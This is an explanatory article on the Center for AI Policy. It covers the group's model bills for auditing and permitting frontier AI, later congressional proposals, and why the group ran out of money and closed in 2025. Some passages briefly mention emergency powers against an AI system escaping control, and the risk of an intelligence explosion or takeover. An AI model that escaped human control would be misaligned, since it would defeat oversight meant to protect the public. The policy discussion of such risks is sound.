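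The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) kept the same broad themes but was more specific. It asked Congress to protect AI employees who report that their company has broken the law, abandoned a public safety commitment or built a model that could cause critical harm. Covering broken commitments mattered because an employee who reported one might otherwise have had no legal violation to cite.

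CAIP wanted AI companies to report cybersecurity breaches to the government and discuss good practice with security researchers. Its plan would also have required developers of the most powerful models to write minimum safety plans and share them with the government. CAIP noted that many companies had already committed to this idea, so the law would mostly have held them to their own commitments. This made it a far easier request than a permit requirement.

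*CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits*, the Center for AI Policy's response to the Trump administration's request for ideas in March 2025, mainly recommended requiring outside auditors to examine advanced AI systems for national security risks. Mandatory audits were also central to the new model bill that CAIP released the following month.

### A bill for a Republican Congress

Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress in November 2024. CAIP's first model bill, which proposed a new agency and broad regulatory powers, was unlikely to win their support. Green-Lowe described the redraft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, as a "more Republican-friendly scheme" that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

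Under the 2025 bill, a developer of a frontier system would have to get independent auditors to confirm that it had adequate safeguards against a catastrophe. A small federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit. It could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit, or refuse to let the developer deploy the system.

Green-Lowe argued that auditors would have the bargaining power to insist on proper access if a company needed a satisfactory audit before it could sell its product. Some developers already hired outside evaluators, but no law required it, and a company could limit what an evaluator saw. He wrote that most evaluators got only a preview version that lacked some of the final model's abilities, and that they often had to rush.

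A well-known weakness of private auditing is that auditors may go easy on companies to keep their business. CAIP wanted government experts to check the audits, so much would depend on how good those experts were. The bill therefore gave the office special powers to recruit technical staff quickly and pay them closer to market salaries.

| | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Registration and testing from 10^24 FLOP; permits for "high-concern" systems | General-purpose systems whose developers spend at least $1 billion on training |
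| Permits | Hardware, training, model weights and deployment | Deployment |
| Who assesses safety | Government "AI Judges", with help from private evaluators | Private auditors, whose work a federal office reviews |
| Hardware | Registry of high-performance chips | Security and customer checks at the largest data centers; reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 AI chips in a quarter |
| Private lawsuits | Strict liability and punitive damages | Only for groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
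| Emergencies | Presidential emergency of up to a year, with power to halt all frontier development | Power to act against a system that is causing catastrophic harm or escaping control; compensation for innocent parties |

The new scope addressed the complaint CAIP had faced since 2023, because hobbyists, university departments and most companies do not spend $1 billion on training. The 2025 bill also exempted narrow systems outright.

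A threshold in dollars has its own problem, because training gets cheaper. If training costs fell by half each year, a model that cost $1.6 billion to train would cost $800 million a year later, and a second company could build an equally dangerous system without a permit. Green-Lowe told a critic that the head of the new office could update the bill's technical thresholds by regulation, including to allow for more efficient algorithms. The office would have to notice the change before a company built such a system.

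Requiring a permit only for deployment made the bill simpler, but an intelligence explosion, one of the dangers that most worried CAIP, could begin inside a company before it applied to release anything. An audit just before release might come too late, though data-center security and emergency powers would offer some protection.

CAIP cut back the right to sue even more sharply. Victims of an AI system that caused $100 million of damage could have sued under the 2024 bill, but the 2025 bill set a minimum of $1 billion, so they would have to rely on existing law. The federal government could still sue on the public's behalf over major security risks. Developers, makers of add-on software and users who together caused a catastrophe would remain jointly liable.

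Green-Lowe defended the emergency powers more carefully than CAIP had in 2024. He accepted that they would be useless if an AI system took control almost instantly, and unnecessary if people lost power so gradually that Congress had time to pass ordinary laws. He wanted them for cases that unfold over days or weeks. He thought that without rules agreed in advance, officials might hesitate while they worked out what the law allowed, or overreact and nationalize the whole industry.

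Claudia Wilson estimated the bill's combined cost to government and industry. She finished in CAIP's last normal week of work, about a month after the bill came out, so CAIP's lobbyists had to present the bill during its first weeks without a finished estimate. Kraus called her work "a careful mathematical estimate" but gave neither the total nor the method in the newsletter.

The Center for AI Policy had little time to present the bill. In May 2025, Green-Lowe's list of next steps still included making sure that committee staff had received and understood it. On its website, the group called the bill "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. It also offered to help congressional offices split off parts of the bill and said it did not mind who got the credit.

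### Too weak or too ambitious?

Some people who shared CAIP's fears thought it should ask for a ban or pause on research into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Green-Lowe agreed that a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce it. But he said congressional staff met the idea with blank stares and quickly ended the meeting, while they invited CAIP back when it talked about mandatory audits.

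He also argued that the bill would make a later pause possible. The government had no list of the country's data centers and did not know who owned advanced chips. If it decided to halt development, it would first have to hire experts, agree on standards and collect data, which he thought would take at least several months. CAIP's bill would start that work immediately. This is a strong argument for the hardware provisions, even for someone who expects the audits to achieve little.

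Others thought CAIP should concentrate on bills that could pass that year, such as those funding voluntary federal standards or computers for academics studying AI. CAIP did support such bills, and it organized an open letter from twelve organizations in November 2024. But Green-Lowe said that larger or better-placed groups were already working on these bills, and that Congress would naturally want to pass them once it returned to AI. Few other organizations were willing to ask openly for binding rules.

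His prediction about the easy bills now looks too optimistic. One of them, which CAIP endorsed in 2024, would have given the government's AI testing center a basis in law. In 2026, the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* described a new draft bill that would do the same, so the center still had no such basis. This gives some support to the view that CAIP should have put more effort into modest bills.

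Green-Lowe also had to answer the objection that regulation would let China win the AI race. He replied that the bill would slow China down too, because better security at American data centers would make technology harder to steal or copy. He argued that the United States would lose the race because of the delay only if China were so close behind that three extra weeks of testing decided it, and that winning would be worth something only if a recklessly built superintelligence turned out to share its makers' values. He thought it very unlikely that both were true.

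The three weeks are the weak point in Green-Lowe's argument. Companies release many models, and short delays could add up if a company had to finish one audit before starting its next project. CAIP's 2024 bill had allowed 60 days for a single decision. The argument is much stronger if auditors can do most of their testing while the company is still developing the model.

### Federal law after CAIP

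Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, about four months after CAIP closed. Their bill would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's code and weights. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

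Like CAIP's 2025 bill, this proposal would require outside scrutiny before a frontier model could be released. But the government would do the testing, and it would ban deployment only for developers who refused to cooperate. A company that cooperated could still release its model after alarming results, whereas CAIP's bill would have let officials block the release.

The resemblance does not show that the senators borrowed from CAIP. Green-Lowe noted that they had published a one-page framework for AI legislation in September 2023, seven months before CAIP released its first bill.

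In 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a much broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, its binding duties would fall mainly on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office defines "independent verification organizations," among other terms.

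In July he introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which comes closer to CAIP's 2025 design. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the government would license private verifiers, and every very large frontier developer would have to retain one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary for a possible emergency order.

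Obernolte's office had dealt with CAIP before, since he was one of the sponsors who published its endorsements, but that doesn't show that he used its model bill. A critical post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, pointed out that his bill lacked the funding and special hiring powers in his earlier draft. CAIP had put special hiring powers in both of its bills.

Congress has also debated whether federal law should replace state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Obernolte's discussion draft contained a narrower limit on the states. A proposal from Sen. Blackburn's office would require large developers to manage catastrophic risks and would override state rules on the same subject. These proposals show that Green-Lowe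 had reason to warn that Washington might overrule the states.

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law requiring developers to have frontier models independently checked before release. The federal government has a classified program for benchmarking frontier AI, but it is based on an executive order rather than a statute. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticized the order for creating a "trusted partner" status without setting criteria for it.

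Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, including the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Any new law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

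## Why CAIP closed in 2025

CAIP closed because it ran out of money. Its former staff, its funders and outside observers disagree about why donors stopped giving.

### How the money ran out

In 2024, Green-Lowe found donors more easily than employees. But late that year, the Center for AI Policy told potential donors that it had only enough money to last through the first quarter of 2025. It expanded to ten people in January anyway. In May, Green-Lowe announced that funding had fallen by more than half and that CAIP would close unless new money arrived within 30 days.

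He put CAIP's minimum budget at $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month. CAIP had about $150,000 in reserve, enough for about five weeks at that rate. But it also had to pay for unused leave and an orderly closure, so it could operate only until the end of May.

In *Support CAIP's 3-Month Project on Reducing Chem-Bio AI Risk*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, CAIP reported raising $288,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $250,000 from one private donor and $7,000 in smaller gifts over the previous twelve months. The total, $545,000, was about a third of the minimum budget.

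The list may be incomplete, because Green-Lowe later put CAIP's total cost to donors at about $2 million. But CAIP had raised only $673,200 in its first year, so even if all the rest came in the second, that would be about $1.3 million, less than the new team cost. Green-Lowe denied that he had planned badly and called the team's size "modest and conservative" for the money that seemed available in 2024, but paying for the team depended on donations continuing to grow.

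He hoped for money from five sources, but most of it would come too late. The Future of Life Institute would not announce its grants until June, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably not pay until September or October. Talks with the Siegel Foundation had barely begun. Another donor had promised money to a charity that CAIP was setting up, but the tax authorities had not yet approved the charity.

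That left Manifund, where CAIP asked for up to $400,000 for three months' work on the threat of AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons. It would accept as little as $50,000, enough to run the whole organization for about 11 days.

Some individuals did respond. Michael Dickens, who had praised CAIP in a comment on its earlier appeal but had not donated, gave $10,000. Another reader was unwilling to donate alone, because relationships in Washington take years to produce results and a gift to a group that closed the next month would achieve little. This reader wanted a pact in which nobody paid unless the total was large enough. Manifund's $50,000 minimum worked similarly, but it was far too low to guarantee CAIP's survival.

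Kraus announced the closure in the last regular newsletter. He wrote that new donations might still revive CAIP and that it might support some small projects. One more podcast episode was coming, and he hoped to keep publishing similar analysis under his own name. In June, Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP could no longer pay anyone. He kept the corporation and website going and offered to return full-time if funding appeared.

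### Could CAIP have shrunk?

Green-Lowe argued that a smaller CAIP could not do its job. If it lost one of its two lobbyists, it would have to stop meeting regularly with some important offices. The lobbyists also needed policy and technical experts, organizers and a communications director to support them. Events, office space and administration together took less than a tenth of the budget, so cutting them would save little. Salaries were already below the market rate, and when CAIP offered even less in 2024, the applicants tended to have "serious and obvious problems".

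These are good reasons to think that a smaller CAIP would have been weaker, but they don't show that it was impossible. Ten people cost $1.6 million, so four would have cost about $640,000, roughly what CAIP raised in its first year, when it managed with about that many staff. In its Manifund appeal, CAIP had warned that it would have to "downsize", not close. But by May there was little time to reorganize, and some employees were already looking for other jobs with Green-Lowe's encouragement.

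CAIP's 501(c)(4) status also made the money harder to replace. Donors got no tax deduction, and charities that give too much to such groups can endanger their own tax status. Many foundations, corporate matching programs and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money already set aside for charity) cannot give to them at all. Tristan Williams, CAIP's former research fellow, estimated that these restrictions closed off about 38 percent of US giving.

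Green-Lowe thought about 40 percent of CAIP's work could qualify for charitable money, so he was setting up the companion charity. Other lobby groups were also short of 501(c)(4) donations. The AI Policy Network (AIPN) needed at least $400,000 in such donations to get through the rest of 2025.

### What the funders said

Green-Lowe named eight funders that had turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the blogger Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. MIRI refused even though its own Nate Soares had served on CAIP's board.

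The refusals were less sudden than they appear from the list. The Long-Term Future Fund had already rejected CAIP in March 2024, when other donors were still generous. Someone from Manifund replied to the appeal that Manifund had not spoken with CAIP before, and offered to commit at least $50,000 if CAIP reached its minimum funding goal on Manifund.

In May, Green-Lowe wrote that none of the eight had been able to share any specific criticism, but an email he later published shows that Open Philanthropy had given some. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas and some of its work educating policymakers and organizing supporters, but doubted its "political aptitudes". It considered CAIP's lobbying record better than it had first thought but still not strong enough. It added that several groups were now doing good advocacy and there were not enough donors to fund them all.

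Open Philanthropy also pointed out that an ordinary charity could do the educational work for which it had praised CAIP. This was a serious objection because the main reason to give CAIP scarce 501(c)(4) money was its lobbying. If lobbying was CAIP's weak point, a donor could achieve more by funding a better lobby and leaving the education to a charity.

Longview told CAIP that it was doing good work but that Longview's donors could not fund every promising opportunity in AI policy. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP blurred the line between unreliable AI and AI that kills everyone, and that it might give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe replied by citing three recent articles in which CAIP had openly discussed existential risk. The worry had some basis, since CAIP had removed a mention of human extinction from its launch announcement in 2023.

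Funders also had reasons to be more careful with advocacy than with research. A bad research paper usually just wastes money, but a clumsy lobbying campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law. Green-Lowe valued the durability of federal law, but it would also make a mistake hard to undo. Williams replied that Congress could write expiry dates into AI laws, that CAIP had built relationships with offices in both parties, and that AI would become a political issue whatever safety advocates did.

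Some funders feared that a weak group would use up congressional staffers' limited time and keep them from meeting better advocates. Williams thought that one good meeting was more likely to lead to others. He cited Representative Bill Foster, who attended other AI safety events after visiting CAIP's exhibition. This is weak evidence because Foster is only one congressman and was already interested, but the funders' claim has no better support.

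A critical reader of Green-Lowe's appeal warned small donors about adverse selection, arguing that a group is probably worse than it looks if every major funder has examined it and declined. Funders often know things that outsiders don't, and they have strong reasons not to criticize a group in public. Green-Lowe answered that he would probably have accepted the funders' judgment if anyone had told him whom CAIP had offended or which of its proposals were unrealistic.

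### Larsen's departure and CAIP's mistakes

Larsen left in spring 2024, less than a year after the launch. According to Green-Lowe, he had found political change harder than he expected. He was also frustrated that CAIP was not powerful enough to succeed in the short time he thought remained before companies deployed superintelligence. He wanted to do research, long-form writing and forecasting, but CAIP's daily work offered little of that.

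One reader guessed that donors had trusted Larsen personally and lost confidence when he left. Another thought this would be a poor reason to defund a working organization, and Green-Lowe agreed. He wrote that Larsen had lost interest "mostly for private reasons" and that funders had given Larsen's departure far too much weight.

This does not fit well with Green-Lowe's own account of why Larsen left. In that account, only the mismatch of skills was a private matter. Larsen, a founder, also left because he judged that CAIP would probably fail. Green-Lowe said he agreed, but thought the attempt was still worthwhile because the stakes were so high. A donor could reasonably disagree, especially if other groups had better odds. But Larsen's departure cannot be the whole explanation, because several donors were still giving large sums in 2024.

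In a personal account of the closure written in September 2025, Williams put more of the blame on CAIP itself. He wrote that CAIP had hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked important skills, including technical expertise. It then had to reorganize, but some people were still in the wrong jobs afterward. Its staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, which contributed to the early departure of two founding members.

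His account is credible partly because he was criticizing an organization he had worked for and still admired. He first thought that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but changed his mind after several people familiar with the funding world, whom he did not name, told him that CAIP's own problems mattered more. Green-Lowe's recollection that he hired suitable people as quickly as he could find them supports the point about speed.

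### Research or advocacy?

Green-Lowe made his broader case in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. Researchers had already produced plenty of good ideas, he wrote, but hardly anyone was turning them into bills and persuading Congress to pass them. He blamed the imbalance partly on grantmakers' backgrounds and partly on their informal methods.

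To support the first point, he reviewed the public profiles of grantmakers at five large AI safety funders. He found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with minor political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person with minor experience as 15 percent of one, for a total of five experts. He counted 19 researchers by a similar method, almost four for every expert in advocacy.

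The weights are arbitrary, but they don't exaggerate the imbalance. Counting only the clear cases would have given a ratio of 15 to 1. Researchers plausibly find research proposals easier to appreciate, but a general preference for research cannot explain why funders chose other advocacy groups over CAIP. Open Philanthropy had supported Americans for Responsible Innovation, a large advocacy group, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported several.

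Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish their criteria and score each application against them. He had spent five years helping run such a scoring system for homelessness services, where programs could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance. One grantmaker objected that groups would chase the score. If meetings earned points, for example, a lobby could schedule hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings and overrule a misleading total if they explained why.

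Green-Lowe's proposal would at least have shown CAIP what it needed to improve, but not which work was most valuable. One major donor told him that it considered how much good a law would do if it passed and how close it had come to passing. On that measure, a bill with a 1 percent chance of passing must do 20 times as much good as one with a 20 percent chance to rank equally. Green-Lowe thought this favored CAIP, because its bills were unlikely to pass but would do far more good if they did. The donor would still have to estimate how much CAIP had changed a bill's chances, because a scoring sheet can't provide that number.

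Readers of the appeal suggested other motives, but these are conjecture. One, who worked in government relations, wondered whether articles like Politico's had frightened donors. Another suspected that funders who had invested in AI companies, or whose friends had, would avoid groups that might slow those companies down. This reader was unsure, and Tallinn's support for CAIP despite his investment in Anthropic is evidence against a simple version of the theory. Williams also doubted that profit was the motive, but thought some funders trusted AI companies to behave responsibly and believed it was too early to lobby against the companies' wishes.

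### How much money went to advocacy?

Williams claimed that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, mainly by 501(c)(4) groups, but this figure was a rough guess. Publicly listed grants suggested less than 2 percent, though funders do not publish every grant and may be especially likely to leave out political ones. Someone familiar with the field gave 2.5 percent as a best guess. At that share, advocacy would receive about $20 million of the roughly $800 million that Williams thought donors spent on AI safety each year.

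His 90 percent confidence interval for the share was 1 to 15 percent, and he estimated total spending at $400 million to $2 billion. Combining the extremes gives a range of $4 million to $300 million for direct advocacy, so "less than 3 percent" is much less certain than it sounds. The share is also weak evidence of whether advocacy deserves more, because the total includes technical research, which can be much more expensive. If the best guess is right, the $1.6 million budget CAIP requested would have taken 8 percent of all the money for direct advocacy.

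### After CAIP

Other advocacy groups continued to raise money. In September 2025 Williams wrote that Encode, which works on state and federal policy, had received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and PauseAI US were looking for donations. A reader of Transformer, an AI news site, wrote in a comment on an article about campaign donations that people in these communities were "increasingly interested in and funding politics and policy".

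Williams did not think any of these groups had replaced CAIP. PauseAI US wanted a treaty banning superintelligence, while others focused on narrower proposals such as chip security. He called for a "CAIP 2.0" that would speak openly about catastrophe and draft strong federal legislation. He had collected CAIP's internal documents to help anyone who wanted to start one, and several people told him they were excited by the idea.

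Larsen joined the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote AI 2027, its widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. After leading the Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe became a senior research manager at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. He helps its scholars make their policy research more useful.
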